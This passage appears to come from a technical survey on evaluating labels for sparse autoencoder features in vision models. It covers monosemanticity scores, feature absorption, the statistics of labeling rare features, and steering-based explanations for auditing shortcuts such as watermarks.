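When scored with DINOv2, the neurons of a CLIP model averaged 0.01, and none scored much higher. SAE features averaged between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the layer and the SAE. Even an SAE with no more features than the layer has neurons outscored about 90% of the neurons, so sparsity helps on its own.

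In contrast, Chiaburu and colleagues found that on bird photographs, DINO's own activations were more monosemantic than SAE features at every layer they tried, although labels predicted them less well. The difference between the two formulas probably explains the conflict. Dividing by all pairs favours units that are active on most images, as a model's own neurons usually are.

Pach and colleagues compared their score with human judgments. In each of 1,000 questions, three raters saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.8.

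The raters never saw images that activate the feature weakly, so the study can't show whether the score detects a second meaning among them. The score includes these images but gives them little weight. Suppose two dog images or two wheel images have a similarity of 0.6, and a dog and a wheel have a similarity of 0. A feature that responds only to dogs scores 0.6. A feature that responds to both scores 0.31 if all 100 images activate it equally. If the wheels activate it a quarter as strongly as the dogs, its score rises to 0.45, although it still responds to the same 100 images.

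*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) also criticizes the score for depending on which encoder is the judge. With CLIP instead of DINOv2, the average for ordinary neurons rises from 0.01 to 0.48, and the averages for SAE features range from 0.52 to 0.63. An encoder that groups pictures by their main object would also give a low score to a feature for blur, even though blur is a single meaning. This makes it hard to interpret the finding in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) that features in one layer of a vision-language model scored 0.49 on images and 0.87 on text.

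More sparsity raises the score but loses information. When Pach and colleagues allowed one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37, but the SAE accounted for only 31% of the variation in the model's activations. With 50 active features, the average score was 0.07 and the SAE accounted for 75% of the variation. A larger SAE can also score lower. In the last layer of CLIP, one SAE type averaged 0.23 with four times as many features as neurons and 0.13 with 64 times as many.

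### One concept spread over many features

Sparse training can also create the opposite problem, feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specialised ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for question marks, periods and commas. Each of these can have a faithful label, but an auditor who finds and switches off a feature for watermarks in the bottom left corner may leave three others active for the remaining corners.

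Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general feature remains but misses some cases that specialised features detect instead. In an example from *Tree SAE* (2026), a feature for female names stops responding to "Lily" because another feature detects that name.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that absorption happens because it makes the SAE's activations sparser without worsening reconstruction. Suppose a model represents a dalmatian as a "dog" direction plus a "dalmatian" direction. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two active features for every dalmatian. If the dalmatian feature's decoder vector instead points along the sum of both directions, that feature alone reconstructs the dalmatian and the dog feature can stay inactive. For 10 dalmatians and 90 other dogs, the total number of activations falls from 110 to 100.

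In this example, the label "dog" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95. Few evaluators would question it, and the images that activate the feature most strongly would not show the exception. An auditor who used the feature to count dogs would still miss every dalmatian. The exactly faithful label is "dogs except dalmatians", but an explainer can write it only if its examples include a dalmatian that doesn't activate the feature.

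The same survey reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in a sweep of dictionaries, with higher rates in larger and sparser ones. The evidence comes mainly from language models, so the rate for image models is less certain.

### Matching features to human annotations

Klotz and colleagues look for the features that detect each human-annotated attribute, and they designed their test to allow for split features. Their images are bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as bill shape, and everyday scenes for 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE on the class-token vectors of CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

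The simplest match is the single feature with the highest F1 for the attribute. To combine several features, the researchers use a step-by-step search:

1. They choose the feature that best matches the attribute, using a version of F1 that favours precision. A feature may cover only part of the attribute, because others can cover the rest.
2. They remove the images on which that feature is active from the list of images still to cover.
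3. They choose the feature that best matches the remaining images.
4. They stop after three features, or sooner if another feature wouldn't raise the F1 of the whole set. The set counts as active if any of its features is.

Removing the covered images prevents the search from choosing several features that detect the same thing. Taking the features with the highest individual scores instead works badly. With ten features per attribute, one SAE with 2,048 features scored 0.16 on scenes this way and 0.40 with the step-by-step search. When the researchers allowed up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer.

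These scores are F1 values minus the F1 of an untrained SAE with random weights. The correction is necessary because a larger dictionary has more features that match an attribute by luck, so even an untrained SAE's F1 rises with dictionary size.

Trained SAEs clearly beat untrained ones and random activations on the matching score, but the MonoSemanticity score, averaged over all features, barely differed among the three. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the MonoSemanticity score was designed for single features, not whole SAEs, but the result is still a reason not to use its average to choose between dictionaries.

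Matching can't separate an attribute from whatever accompanies it, so the researchers also made pairs of images that differ in one thing. An image editor changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted, for example, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. After filtering, they had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. For each pair, they check whether the matched set of features switches on or off:

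$$\delta = \max_{i \in I} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I} z_i$$

Here $I$ is the set of features matched to the attribute. $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active before the edit and 0 otherwise, and $\hat z_i$ is the same for after the edit. The final score, TAPAScore, is the average $\delta$ for attributes the editor added minus the average $\delta$ for those it removed. Features that respond correctly give a positive score. Untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero.

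Edited pictures are imperfect evidence. Human reviewers rejected 36% of the scene pairs that had passed an automatic check, mostly because the edit had left part of the object in place. They reviewed every scene pair that was kept but not every bird pair, and a blind recheck suggested that about 10% of the unreviewed bird pairs are faulty.

### Larger dictionaries

For every type of SAE, sets of features matched attributes better than single features did. But all the SAEs still did much worse than classifiers trained directly on the image vectors to detect each attribute. The encoders therefore contain information about these attributes that the SAEs don't turn into separate features.

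The effect of dictionary size depended on the type of SAE. The table shows the results for CLIP with sets of up to three features.

| SAE type | Birds: matching | Birds: response to edits | Scenes: response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | best at 2,048 features | best at a small size, then falls sharply | falls beyond about 1,000 features |
| BatchTopK | best at 512 | follows matching closely | falls beyond about 1,000 features |
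| Matryoshka | best at 256 | follows matching closely | best at 2,048, but low overall |
| JumpReLU | best at 4,096 | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 |

On scenes, matching improved with dictionary size for all four SAE types and then levelled off, but for three of them the response to edits got worse in the larger dictionaries. A larger dictionary can therefore score better on annotated photographs and be worse at detecting a real change. Across all the SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated on birds, but on scenes the correlation was near zero for sets of features and negative for single features. The decline in response to edits was milder with DINOv2, and its Matryoshka SAEs responded better to bird edits as they got larger.

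One match in a TopK SAE with 2,048 features shows how the two scores can differ. The four images that most strongly activated the best feature for "sports ball" were all of tennis, and one of them showed no ball. If an editor removes the ball from a tennis photograph, the court and the racket are still there, so a feature for tennis would stay active. Labeling the feature from the annotations would have given "sports ball", and matching on ordinary photographs could not have corrected the mistake.

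Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but that advice may not apply to much larger dictionaries, such as Dreyer and colleagues' 30,000 features. Some of the decline on birds could also come from overfitting. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, reconstruction error on new bird photographs rose as the dictionary grew, which suggests that the photo collection was too small for so many features.

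The edits also switched matched sets on or off for attributes that the editor was not supposed to change, 21% of the time on birds and 12% on scenes. The researchers consider these rates low, but the rate on birds is about one in five. The data don't show how much of this switching came from unselective features and how much from accidental changes to the picture.

The method also depends on what people chose to annotate. Features matched to "orange upperparts" were also active on birds with orange underparts, so they seem to detect the colour regardless of where it is on the bird. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of the unmatched features respond to backgrounds or simple visual properties. The bird attributes describe only the bird, so a feature for branches would have no correct match.

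## Why are rarely active features hard to label?

Klotz and colleagues could check features against attributes that annotators had marked on thousands of photographs. Most features in a large dictionary have far fewer examples. Doubling a dictionary's size halves the average activation frequency if the number of active features per image stays the same. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for a language model, features also tend to activate less often in wider dictionaries.

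### Too few images

A feature that is active on one image in 10,000 will be active on about five of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. If the explainer uses all five to write the label, none are left to test it. If it uses three, two are left, so the measured recall can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

Five images are also too few to write a good label. If 100 properties, such as "outdoors" or "in daylight", each hold for half of all images, then about three of them will hold for all of five unrelated images by coincidence, since each has a 1/32 chance of doing so. The explainer can't distinguish these from what activates the feature. With 20 images, such coincidences almost disappear.

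The better procedures need many more examples. Meissen and colleagues got their best labels for faces from 24 active images and tested each label on up to 100 others. Finding 124 active images takes a probe dataset of about 62,000 images for a feature that is active on 0.2% of them, the average in Dreyer and colleagues' dictionary. For a feature that is active on one image in 10,000, it takes about 1.24 million, roughly the size of ImageNet's training set.

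A feature can also seem rare because the probe dataset lacks what it responds to. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that, in a dictionary of about 131,000 text features, 15% were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens and 30% were active at most 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%. A feature that looks dead on one dataset may therefore be active on another. Similarly, a vision feature for one hospital's scanner tag would look dead on ImageNet.

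Generated images can test a label without natural examples, but this test barely penalises a label that is too narrow. Ferrando and colleagues avoid the shortage of natural examples when writing the label, because they intervene on a blank image and need no probe dataset.

### When most matches are false

Suppose a judge uses a label to sort images, with precision and recall both 0.70 on a balanced test of 100 active and 100 inactive images. A recall of 0.70 means that the judge accepts 70 of the active images. A precision of 0.70 means that the judge also accepts 30 of the inactive ones, a false-positive rate of 0.30.

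Now let the judge sort 10,000 images, of which 1% activate the feature. The judge accepts 70 of the 100 active images and 2,970 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so precision falls to 2.3%. At a frequency of 0.1%, it falls to 0.2%. In general, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and activation frequency $\gamma$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\gamma}{r\gamma + f(1-\gamma)}$$

The table applies this formula with a recall of 0.70.

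| Activation frequency | False-positive rate 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 70% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 21% | 72% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 19% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 19% |

A published balanced score of 0.70 is usually an average over many labels, so it doesn't mean that nearly all the matches are wrong for every label. If 30 out of 100 labels apply to every image and the other 70 never apply to an image where their feature is inactive, the mean false-positive rate is 0.30, but 70 labels have perfect precision.

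The false-positive rate also depends on which inactive images the test includes. Most images in a large collection are unrelated to a given label and easy for a judge to reject, such as a bus for the label "spotted breast". A test with many lookalikes will therefore overstate the false-positive rate on the whole collection. A judge who expects half the images to match may also accept more doubtful ones than a judge who expects one in 1,000 to match.

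The calculation limits what a small balanced test can establish. A judge that makes no mistakes on 100 randomly chosen inactive images could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. For a feature with a frequency of 0.1%, precision could then be as low as 2.3%. Establishing that at least half the matches are right would require the judge to make no mistakes on about 4,300 inactive images. A lightweight simulator such as SigLIP can process that many, but its own mistakes then limit the result.

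The same problem affects human raters. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated two error rates, the lower of which was 13%. Even at that rate, if a concept is present in 0.1% of images, fewer than 1% of a single rater's yes answers are right. When three raters all say yes, they are right 23% of the time.

These figures come from a statistical model in which raters err equally often on every image. Real raters probably make fewer mistakes on images that look nothing like the concept. Choosing images by activation alone, without SigLIP's guesses, also beat random sampling in the study, and this method is useful for concepts that SigLIP doesn't recognise.

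### Do rare features get worse labels?

These difficulties concern the evidence for a label. Rare features might also be harder to describe, but vision studies generally can't show whether they are, because they report average scores without breaking them down by feature frequency.

The closest evidence comes from *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. The model takes chest X-rays and text as input and writes reports, but the SAE decomposes activations from the model's language component, not its image encoder. GPT-4o wrote and tested the labels using only text. The researchers found no correlation between how often a feature was active and its F1 on the detection test.

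Some of the most frequent features had poor labels. The feature active on 99.3% of samples scored 0.40, and another active on 86.8% scored 0.67. The feature for a raised half of the diaphragm, active on only 159 of 500,000 samples, scored 0.97.

That high score probably rests on very few examples. The researchers used half of the patients to write labels and the other half to test them, and took the active test samples from the strongest fifth of activations. An even split would put about 80 of the 159 samples in the test half, so the strongest fifth would be about 16. The test also had at most about 100 inactive samples. If the label wrongly applied to 1% of all inactive samples, or about 5,000, its precision on the full set would be about 3%.

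One reason to suspect such errors is that another feature in the same dictionary has nearly the same label, "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm". If the two features are active on different samples, each label wrongly covers the other feature's samples, and 100 randomly chosen inactive samples would rarely include any of these. Across the dictionary, recall was consistently higher than precision even on this mostly balanced test, so the labels tended to be too broad.

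Evidence from other kinds of model also gives little reason to think that rare features are inherently hard to interpret. In text experiments by EleutherAI and Northwestern University, larger dictionaries got higher label scores, although their features tend to be rarer. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that predicts protein structures. It first compared two groups of features matched on frequency and found no difference, because both came from a high-frequency band where almost no feature was clearly interpretable. Among less frequent features, 61 of 141 passed a test in which a judge had to pick out the one example that didn't belong.

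Most of these tests use about as many inactive examples for a rare feature as for a common one, so they measure how recognisable the feature's examples are, not how many of a label's matches in a full dataset are wrong. A more informative study would report precision on the full dataset for each frequency band. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which predicts a language model's features from text embeddings, reports its scores by frequency band because the baseline accuracy depends on frequency.

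### Features that never get a score

Researchers often score only a selection of features, and their selections tend to exclude rare ones. Chiaburu and colleagues rank features by their average activation over all images, including those where the feature is inactive. This average equals the feature's frequency times its mean strength when active. A feature active on 0.5% of images must be 100 times as strong when active as one active on half of them to get the same rank.

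Their minimum of 320 active grid cells also disadvantages features for small details. Each image has 16 cells, so a feature for whole scenes can reach the minimum with 21 photographs. A feature for a watermark that fits in one cell must be active on more than 320 of the 5,794 bird photographs, or 5.5%.

The undefined scores mentioned earlier can remove most of the selected units. When Chiaburu and colleagues scored neurons directly, without an SAE, in an early layer of the image encoder DINO, 181 of the 200 neurons dropped out, so the layer's mean score of 0.30 describes only 19 neurons.

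Other studies select features by importance. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of how well people understand the features of vision models, chooses a representative set of ImageNet images and explains the features that matter most to classifying each one. A rare feature can be included only if one of the chosen images activates it. The table compares this selection method with those of other studies.

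| Study | Model | Features in the results | Effect on rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiaburu and colleagues | Image encoders | The 200 with the highest average activation, out of 12,288 | Excludes most of them |
| *From Activation to Intervention* | Image encoders | 1,000 per test, after discarding those more active on backgrounds | Excludes those without five suitable image pairs |
| *Capability ≠ Interpretability* | Vision models | The most important ones for each chosen image | Excludes those not active on the chosen images |
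| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | Protein model | 141 from the 20th to the 60th percentile of frequency | Excludes the rarest fifth |
| *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* | Radiology model's language component | 16,299 of 16,384 | Includes nearly all |

The radiology study scored nearly a whole dictionary. Of its 16,384 features, 46% had an F1 below 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance level, and only 1.8% scored above 0.75. They note that most earlier work reports on subsets, which makes it hard to know what share of features is normally interpretable.

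Selection only partly explains these low scores. The explainer also never received the X-rays, and the researchers accidentally trained the SAE with its nested groups in reverse order, which they think slightly reduced interpretability. Still, the results are a reason not to apply an average for 200 selected features to the other 12,000.

### Features that miss their own concept

A rare feature can also stay inactive when its concept is present. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, using TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features for each input. If a feature ranks just inside the limit, a small change in the input can push it out even though the model still represents the concept.

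Their experiments used language models, not image models. They took sentences that activate a feature, paraphrased them, and measured the feature's sensitivity:

$$S = P(\text{active on the paraphrase} \mid \text{active on the original})$$

Increasing $k$ from 32 to 128 in SAEs trained on GPT-2 lowered the mean sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497. Dictionary size made hardly any difference. Reconstruction improved as $k$ grew, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction alone would have made rare features less reliable. In the main comparison, sensitivity stayed above 0.95 for features that were active on at least half of the inputs.

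The failures were concentrated near the limit, with 94.1% of the closest active features dropping out on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of the farthest. In one example, a feature ranked 128th, the last active place, fell to 155th after a rewording that preserved the sentence's content.

When a feature fails to activate on an input that its label describes, the miss counts as a false positive for the label. In the largest GPT-2 SAE, rare features had a sensitivity of 0.467 on a separate set of paraphrased sentences. If images of the same concept behaved like these paraphrases, a label that named the concept exactly would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.47, for an F1 of 0.64. A better explainer could not fix this, because the fault would be in the SAE.

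Huang and colleagues also changed the training so that features active on a sentence stay ranked above their competitors on its paraphrase. This raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on the separate sentences, but it didn't help in a Gemma model. It is unclear whether the missed activations are lost concepts, since some features may respond to the wording that a paraphrase changes.

"Rare" in these experiments means active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. The averages exclude less frequent features because there is too little data on them, so the average feature in Dreyer and colleagues' image dictionary would be too rare to include. The ranking step works the same way in image models, but it is unknown how often it drops a feature there. An equivalent test could compare a photograph with a slightly cropped or brightened copy.

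### Watermarks and scanner tags

A feature can be rare in a dataset and still matter greatly to an auditor. Suppose that 20% of the photographs in one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have a watermark that no other class has. The watermark would be on 0.02% of all images, or ten of the 50,000 in the validation set. A classifier could still learn to treat the watermark as almost conclusive evidence for the class.

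Some artifacts are common, however. If one hospital supplies a third of the scans and prints a tag on all of them, a feature for that tag is active on a third of the images. None of the studies above reports how often a watermark or scanner-tag feature is active.

The closest figures are for medical devices in the radiology study. A feature for surgical clips was active on 416 of 500,000 samples and had an F1 of 0.96, while a broad feature for device positions was active on 24,497 and had an F1 of 0.86. Devices can be shortcuts too, because a chest tube often means that doctors have already found a collapsed lung. Rare features can therefore get good labels, but it is unclear how often they do, because the researchers listed mainly features with high scores. GPT-4o would also have had difficulty finding a scanner tag, because it worked only from text and reports rarely mention such tags.

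An auditor can choose a set of images in which a rare artifact is more common. In the ImageNet example, the watermark feature is active on 20% of the photographs in its own class. A label with a recall of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.30 has a precision of about 0.05% over the whole dataset and 37% within the class. The auditor can rank features separately for each class without computing new activations, but a label that passes within one class may still be wrong for the others.

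A user can also start from a single suspicious picture. In the method of Stevens and colleagues, the user highlights patches of an image, and the software sums each feature's activations on them and lists the strongest features with their top-activating images. This can find a feature no matter how rare it is, as long as it is active on the highlighted patches.

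## Does changing a feature give a better label than looking at images?

Researchers can label a feature by changing it inside the model and describing what happens. This avoids two problems with captioning, which are that images can mislead and that there may be too few of them. These labels score worse on most measures than labels written from images, but they avoid a mistake that matters to auditors. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gives better labels than either alone.

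### Describing a blank image

Ferrando and colleagues work with vision-language models, in which an image encoder passes its output to a language model. They label a feature of the encoder in four steps:

1. They give the encoder a plain white image.
2. At the layer where they trained the SAE, they add the feature's decoder vector to the vector of every patch.
3. The remaining layers and the language model run as usual on the changed vectors.
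4. The prompt tells the model that the image highlights some element, either a simple pattern or an abstract concept, and asks for a one-sentence description. The answer is the label.

In symbols, the label $e_i$ for feature $i$ is a sample from the explainer $m$:

$$e_i \sim m\big(e \mid P,\ \tilde I,\ \text{do}(h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d_i)\big)$$

$P$ is the prompt, $\tilde I$ is the white image, $h$ stands for the patch vectors and $d_i$ is the decoder vector. The "do" means the researchers set the value instead of observing it. They chose the strength $\alpha$ using 500 validation features. Black images and random noise gave similar results to white images.

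This method, called steering, needs no probe dataset. It also takes less computing per label, because the prompt contains one image instead of five.

The combined method makes the same change but gives the model the feature's five top-activating images instead of a white image. It needs a probe dataset, so it loses steering's advantage for rare features.

### Steering labels score lower, and combined labels higher

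The researchers trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They scored the labels by three metrics described earlier (IoU, CLIP similarity and AUC on generated images) and by the feature's mean activation on those images. The table shows the results for a middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder.

| Label written from | IoU | AUC | Mean activation | CLIP similarity |
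|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.324 | 0.186 |
| Top images, inactive patches hidden | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.330 | 0.190 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.364 | 0.187 |
| Combined, inactive patches hidden | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.461 | 0.193 |
| Combined, with heatmaps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.505 | 0.189 |

Steering alone has the lowest AUC, but its IoU equals that of the better top-image labels. The combined method beats top images alone on every score, by the widest margin on generated images. With heatmaps, AUC rose from 0.775 to 0.833 for InternVL3 and from 0.857 to 0.908 in a later layer of Gemma 3's encoder. In that later layer, steering alone had the highest IoU, at 0.204 compared with 0.196 for the better combined labels, although the paper describes the combined method as best on all metrics.

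To check that the labels depend on the feature, Ferrando and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 features with the wrong vector, either a random one of the same length or another feature's decoder vector. The AUC fell from 0.69 to about 0.44, slightly worse than chance, and mean activation fell from 0.353 to 0.008. Steering labels therefore contain information about the particular feature.

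In the same check, labels from the wrong vectors still had IoUs of 0.149 and 0.138, about 70% of the score of the proper steering labels, so IoU is a weak test of whether a label fits its feature. The wrong labels probably score this high because a segmentation model often outlines the main object whatever the label, and many features are active there. The IoU gaps between methods, about 0.005, are small by comparison.

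To map the dictionary, the researchers ranked each feature's three labels on all the scores and kept the best. They discarded features whose label had an IoU below 0.2 or a mean activation below 0.3, which left about 5,000 of 7,690 live features (65%). This is not the share of correct labels, because the cut-offs are arbitrary and the researchers used the same scores to choose the labels and to judge them.

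### Backgrounds that became animals

Steering's clearest advantage is on features that respond to backgrounds. Captions of top images tend to name the animal in front, which Ferrando and colleagues call contextual bias. To measure it, they took the 300 features with the largest difference in IoU between steering labels and top-image labels. Gemma 3 27B sorted the labels into "background", "animal" and "other". The table counts the features that had a background label from steering but an animal label from top images.

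| Other method | Gemma 3 encoder | InternVL3 encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Top images with heatmaps | 125 | 125 |
| Combined, with heatmaps | 116 | 117 |
| Top images, inactive patches hidden | 23 | 19 |
| Combined, inactive patches hidden | 12 | 13 |

The preprint gives the first count for Gemma 3, 125 of 300, as 47.7%. But 125 of 300 is 41.7%, which the preprint gives for the same count with InternVL3. The 47.7% is probably a misprint and is worth checking against the published conference version before quoting it.

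Neither percentage is a general error rate, because the researchers picked the features on which the two methods disagreed most. The 125 features are 1.6% of the live features in Gemma 3's SAE. If the steering labels are right, heatmap captions name an animal when the feature represents a background for at least 1.6% of live features. The true share could be much higher, since nobody checked the other 7,390.

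The comparison is also one-sided, because the steering labels determine which features count as backgrounds, so steering can't make this mistake. A fair test would also count the features that steering wrongly labels as backgrounds, or have people decide what each feature responds to.

The combined method with heatmaps had the highest AUC, 0.838, but it gave animal labels to 116 of the 300 features, almost as many as heatmaps alone. Hiding the inactive patches removed most of the bias toward animal labels, even without steering. An auditor looking for background shortcuts would therefore do better with hidden patches and steering, although that combination has an AUC of only 0.788. Wrong animal labels barely lower the AUC, as the branch example showed earlier.

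Steering can also help decide which labels to trust. For both encoders, the closer a feature's top-image label was in meaning to its steering label, the better the top-image label scored on generated images. An auditor could compute both labels for every feature and inspect the features whose labels disagree, as "bird" and "branches" do.

### Turning the change into a picture

*From Activation to Intervention* also changes a feature, but turns the result into an image instead of a sentence. The change to the vector $h_p$ of patch $p$ is

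$$h_p' = h_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_p\, d$$

where $z_p$ is the feature's activation on that patch and $d$ is its decoder vector. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it alone and 4 makes it four times as strong. The researchers add only this difference to the original vector, because decoding the whole list of activations would also bring in the SAE's reconstruction errors. They change only the patches that hold 80% of the feature's activation in the image, with a minimum of four.

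The changed vectors then pass through the encoder's last layer, and a separate pretrained decoder converts them into an image. A viewer can compare versions of the same photograph with less and more of the feature. For one feature, the top images showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature could equally have represented the position of the tail or birds in flight. Strengthening it made the tail whiter, which suggests that it represents the colour.

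Meissen and colleagues used a similar idea to make counterfactual images, but had to train an image generator for each dataset. This is no longer always necessary for natural photographs. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that moves an image's representation along one dictionary entry and renders the result, using a public SAE for CLIP and a downloadable decoder. Other domains, probably including medical images, still need their own decoder.

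### Choosing between two similar images

To compare kinds of evidence, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 information about a feature and two new photographs, and asked which photograph activates the feature more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

Earlier studies ran similar tests with people. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people chose between two images after seeing either synthetic or natural images that strongly activate a unit. They were correct 82% of the time with synthetic images and more often with natural ones. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two covered patches would change a unit's activation more. Synthetic images helped no more than simple alternatives. These results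 suggest that synthetic images do not necessarily explain a unit better than photographs.

The pairs in the new benchmark are deliberately hard. The two photographs must be more similar, as measured by the encoder, than 99% of random pairs, and the feature's activation on one must be under 15% of its activation on the other. The benchmark has 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and encoder, with five pairs per feature. It excludes features with more than 20% of their activation on backgrounds.

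The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The first column averages the published figures for the six combinations of three datasets (two of birds and one of cars) and two encoders.

| Evidence given to GPT-5.6 | Birds and cars | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text label from top images | 60.6 | 74.1 | 71.1 |
| Top images | 64.6 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 66.1 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
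| Top images and low-activation images | 70.6 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three kinds of image | 72.0 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

Text labels did poorly on birds and cars, with accuracies of 59% to 63% in the individual combinations. If a label either settles a pair or leaves the judge guessing, an accuracy of 60.6% means that labels settle about 21% of pairs, because $2 \times 0.606 - 1 = 0.21$. By the same calculation, they settle nearly half of pairs on ImageNet. A correct label such as "white tail feathers" may still be useless for choosing between two white-tailed birds, so the 21% figure doesn't mean that four in five bird labels are wrong.

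When used in addition to low-activation images, reconstructions added 1.1 to 1.8 points in each of the six combinations for birds and cars. On ImageNet, they added 0.4 points with SigLIP 2 and lowered the score by 0.7 points with DINOv3. If reconstructions made no difference and the eight results were independent, at least seven would show a gain about 3.5% of the time. The benefit is probably real, but much smaller than that of adding photographs that don't activate the feature.

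These figures are for images shown directly to the judge. The test of written labels on 200 bird features, mentioned earlier, also included reconstructions.

| Evidence | Judged from the label | Judged from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| All three | 67.1 | 72.9 |

Adding reconstructions raised the label's accuracy by 1.8 points when GPT-5.6 otherwise had only top images, but made no difference when it also had low-activation images. With 1,000 pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even the 1.8-point gain could be noise. For someone who only wants better text labels, low-activation images are therefore the better first addition, and they also take less computing.

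The same experiment gives another reason to distrust CLIP similarity and IoU. The four sets of labels differed in accuracy by more than four points, but their CLIP similarity ranged only from 0.202 to 0.204. The set made from all three kinds of evidence had the lowest IoU (0.232) but nearly the highest accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the models that compute these scores, which recognise common objects better than fine details of birds.

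### Effects and causes

Steering labels are based on a feature's effect, so they may not describe what activates it. An SAE separately learns the encoder weights that determine when a feature is active and the decoder vector that determines what it adds. In language models, Arad and colleagues found few features that both track the input and directly affect the output.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports that only 10% to 15% of the model's neurons and features are steerable. If steering a feature has little effect, a label based on steering can't be informative, which would help explain the low AUC of steering alone.

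The objection is weaker if the label is then tested on images, as Ferrando and colleagues did. Their AUC of 0.675 means that, for many features, the effect of steering is similar enough to what activates the feature to give a useful label.

There are also arguments for starting from a feature's effects. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* cites earlier work arguing that causal evidence holds up better when the data change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used descriptions of a feature's effects to find inputs that activate language-model features that had seemed dead. The same approach could help with image models. About 500 of the 8,192 features in Gemma 3's SAE were not live. Steering each of these could suggest a label, and an image generator could then draw what the label describes to test whether the feature becomes active.

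### Descriptions of things that aren't there

A language model may also describe things that neither the image nor the feature contains. Ferrando and colleagues gave three versions of Gemma 3 the white image and the usual prompt, without steering. The two smaller versions described a blank white space. The largest, which wrote the labels in the main experiments, described a stylised bird in flight. The prompt may encourage this, since it states that something in the image is highlighted.

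Models often describe images they haven't been given. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions and gave the questions to leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions typical of model evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time.

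Steering labels can't be pure invention, because labels from the wrong vectors scored much worse, but some of their details may be invented. For the branch feature, the caption of the top images mentions blossoms and the combined label is "Flowering tree branch," but the steering label describes small, dark berries. The language model may have added the berries because they often grow on thin branches.

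*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in language models. It tested methods in which one language model describes another's activations. On questions from earlier evaluations, the better method averaged 0.64 accuracy with Llama 3, the same as Llama 3 achieved when given only the original text. When the describing model had information that the other model lacked, it used that information in its answers.

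In Ferrando and colleagues' tests, larger language models wrote better steering labels, but the larger model, Gemma 3 27B, also described a flying bird that was not in the unsteered image. A steering label about a flying bird from this model is therefore weak evidence for a bird feature. A useful check is to collect a model's descriptions of the unsteered image and treat similar steering labels with suspicion.

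Training a model not to invent image content may not help with labeling features by steering, because the model might then refuse to describe a steered white image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), such training eliminated invented answers to blank images, though some remained for wrong images of the right kind. The model also declined to answer about some valid images.

### When the picture disagrees with the feature

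Rendering a feature change as an image avoids the language model but depends on the decoder, which is also imperfect. To check the decoder, *From Activation to Intervention* runs the edited image back through the encoder and the SAE. Strengthening a feature should make its activation higher on the edited image than on an unedited reconstruction.

For patch features, the activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. In the remaining cases, the image may show a real difference that has little to do with the feature. Some failures could also occur because the feature was already inactive in the reconstruction before any edit, so weakening it changed nothing. An auditor could run the same check on each image and discard those that fail.

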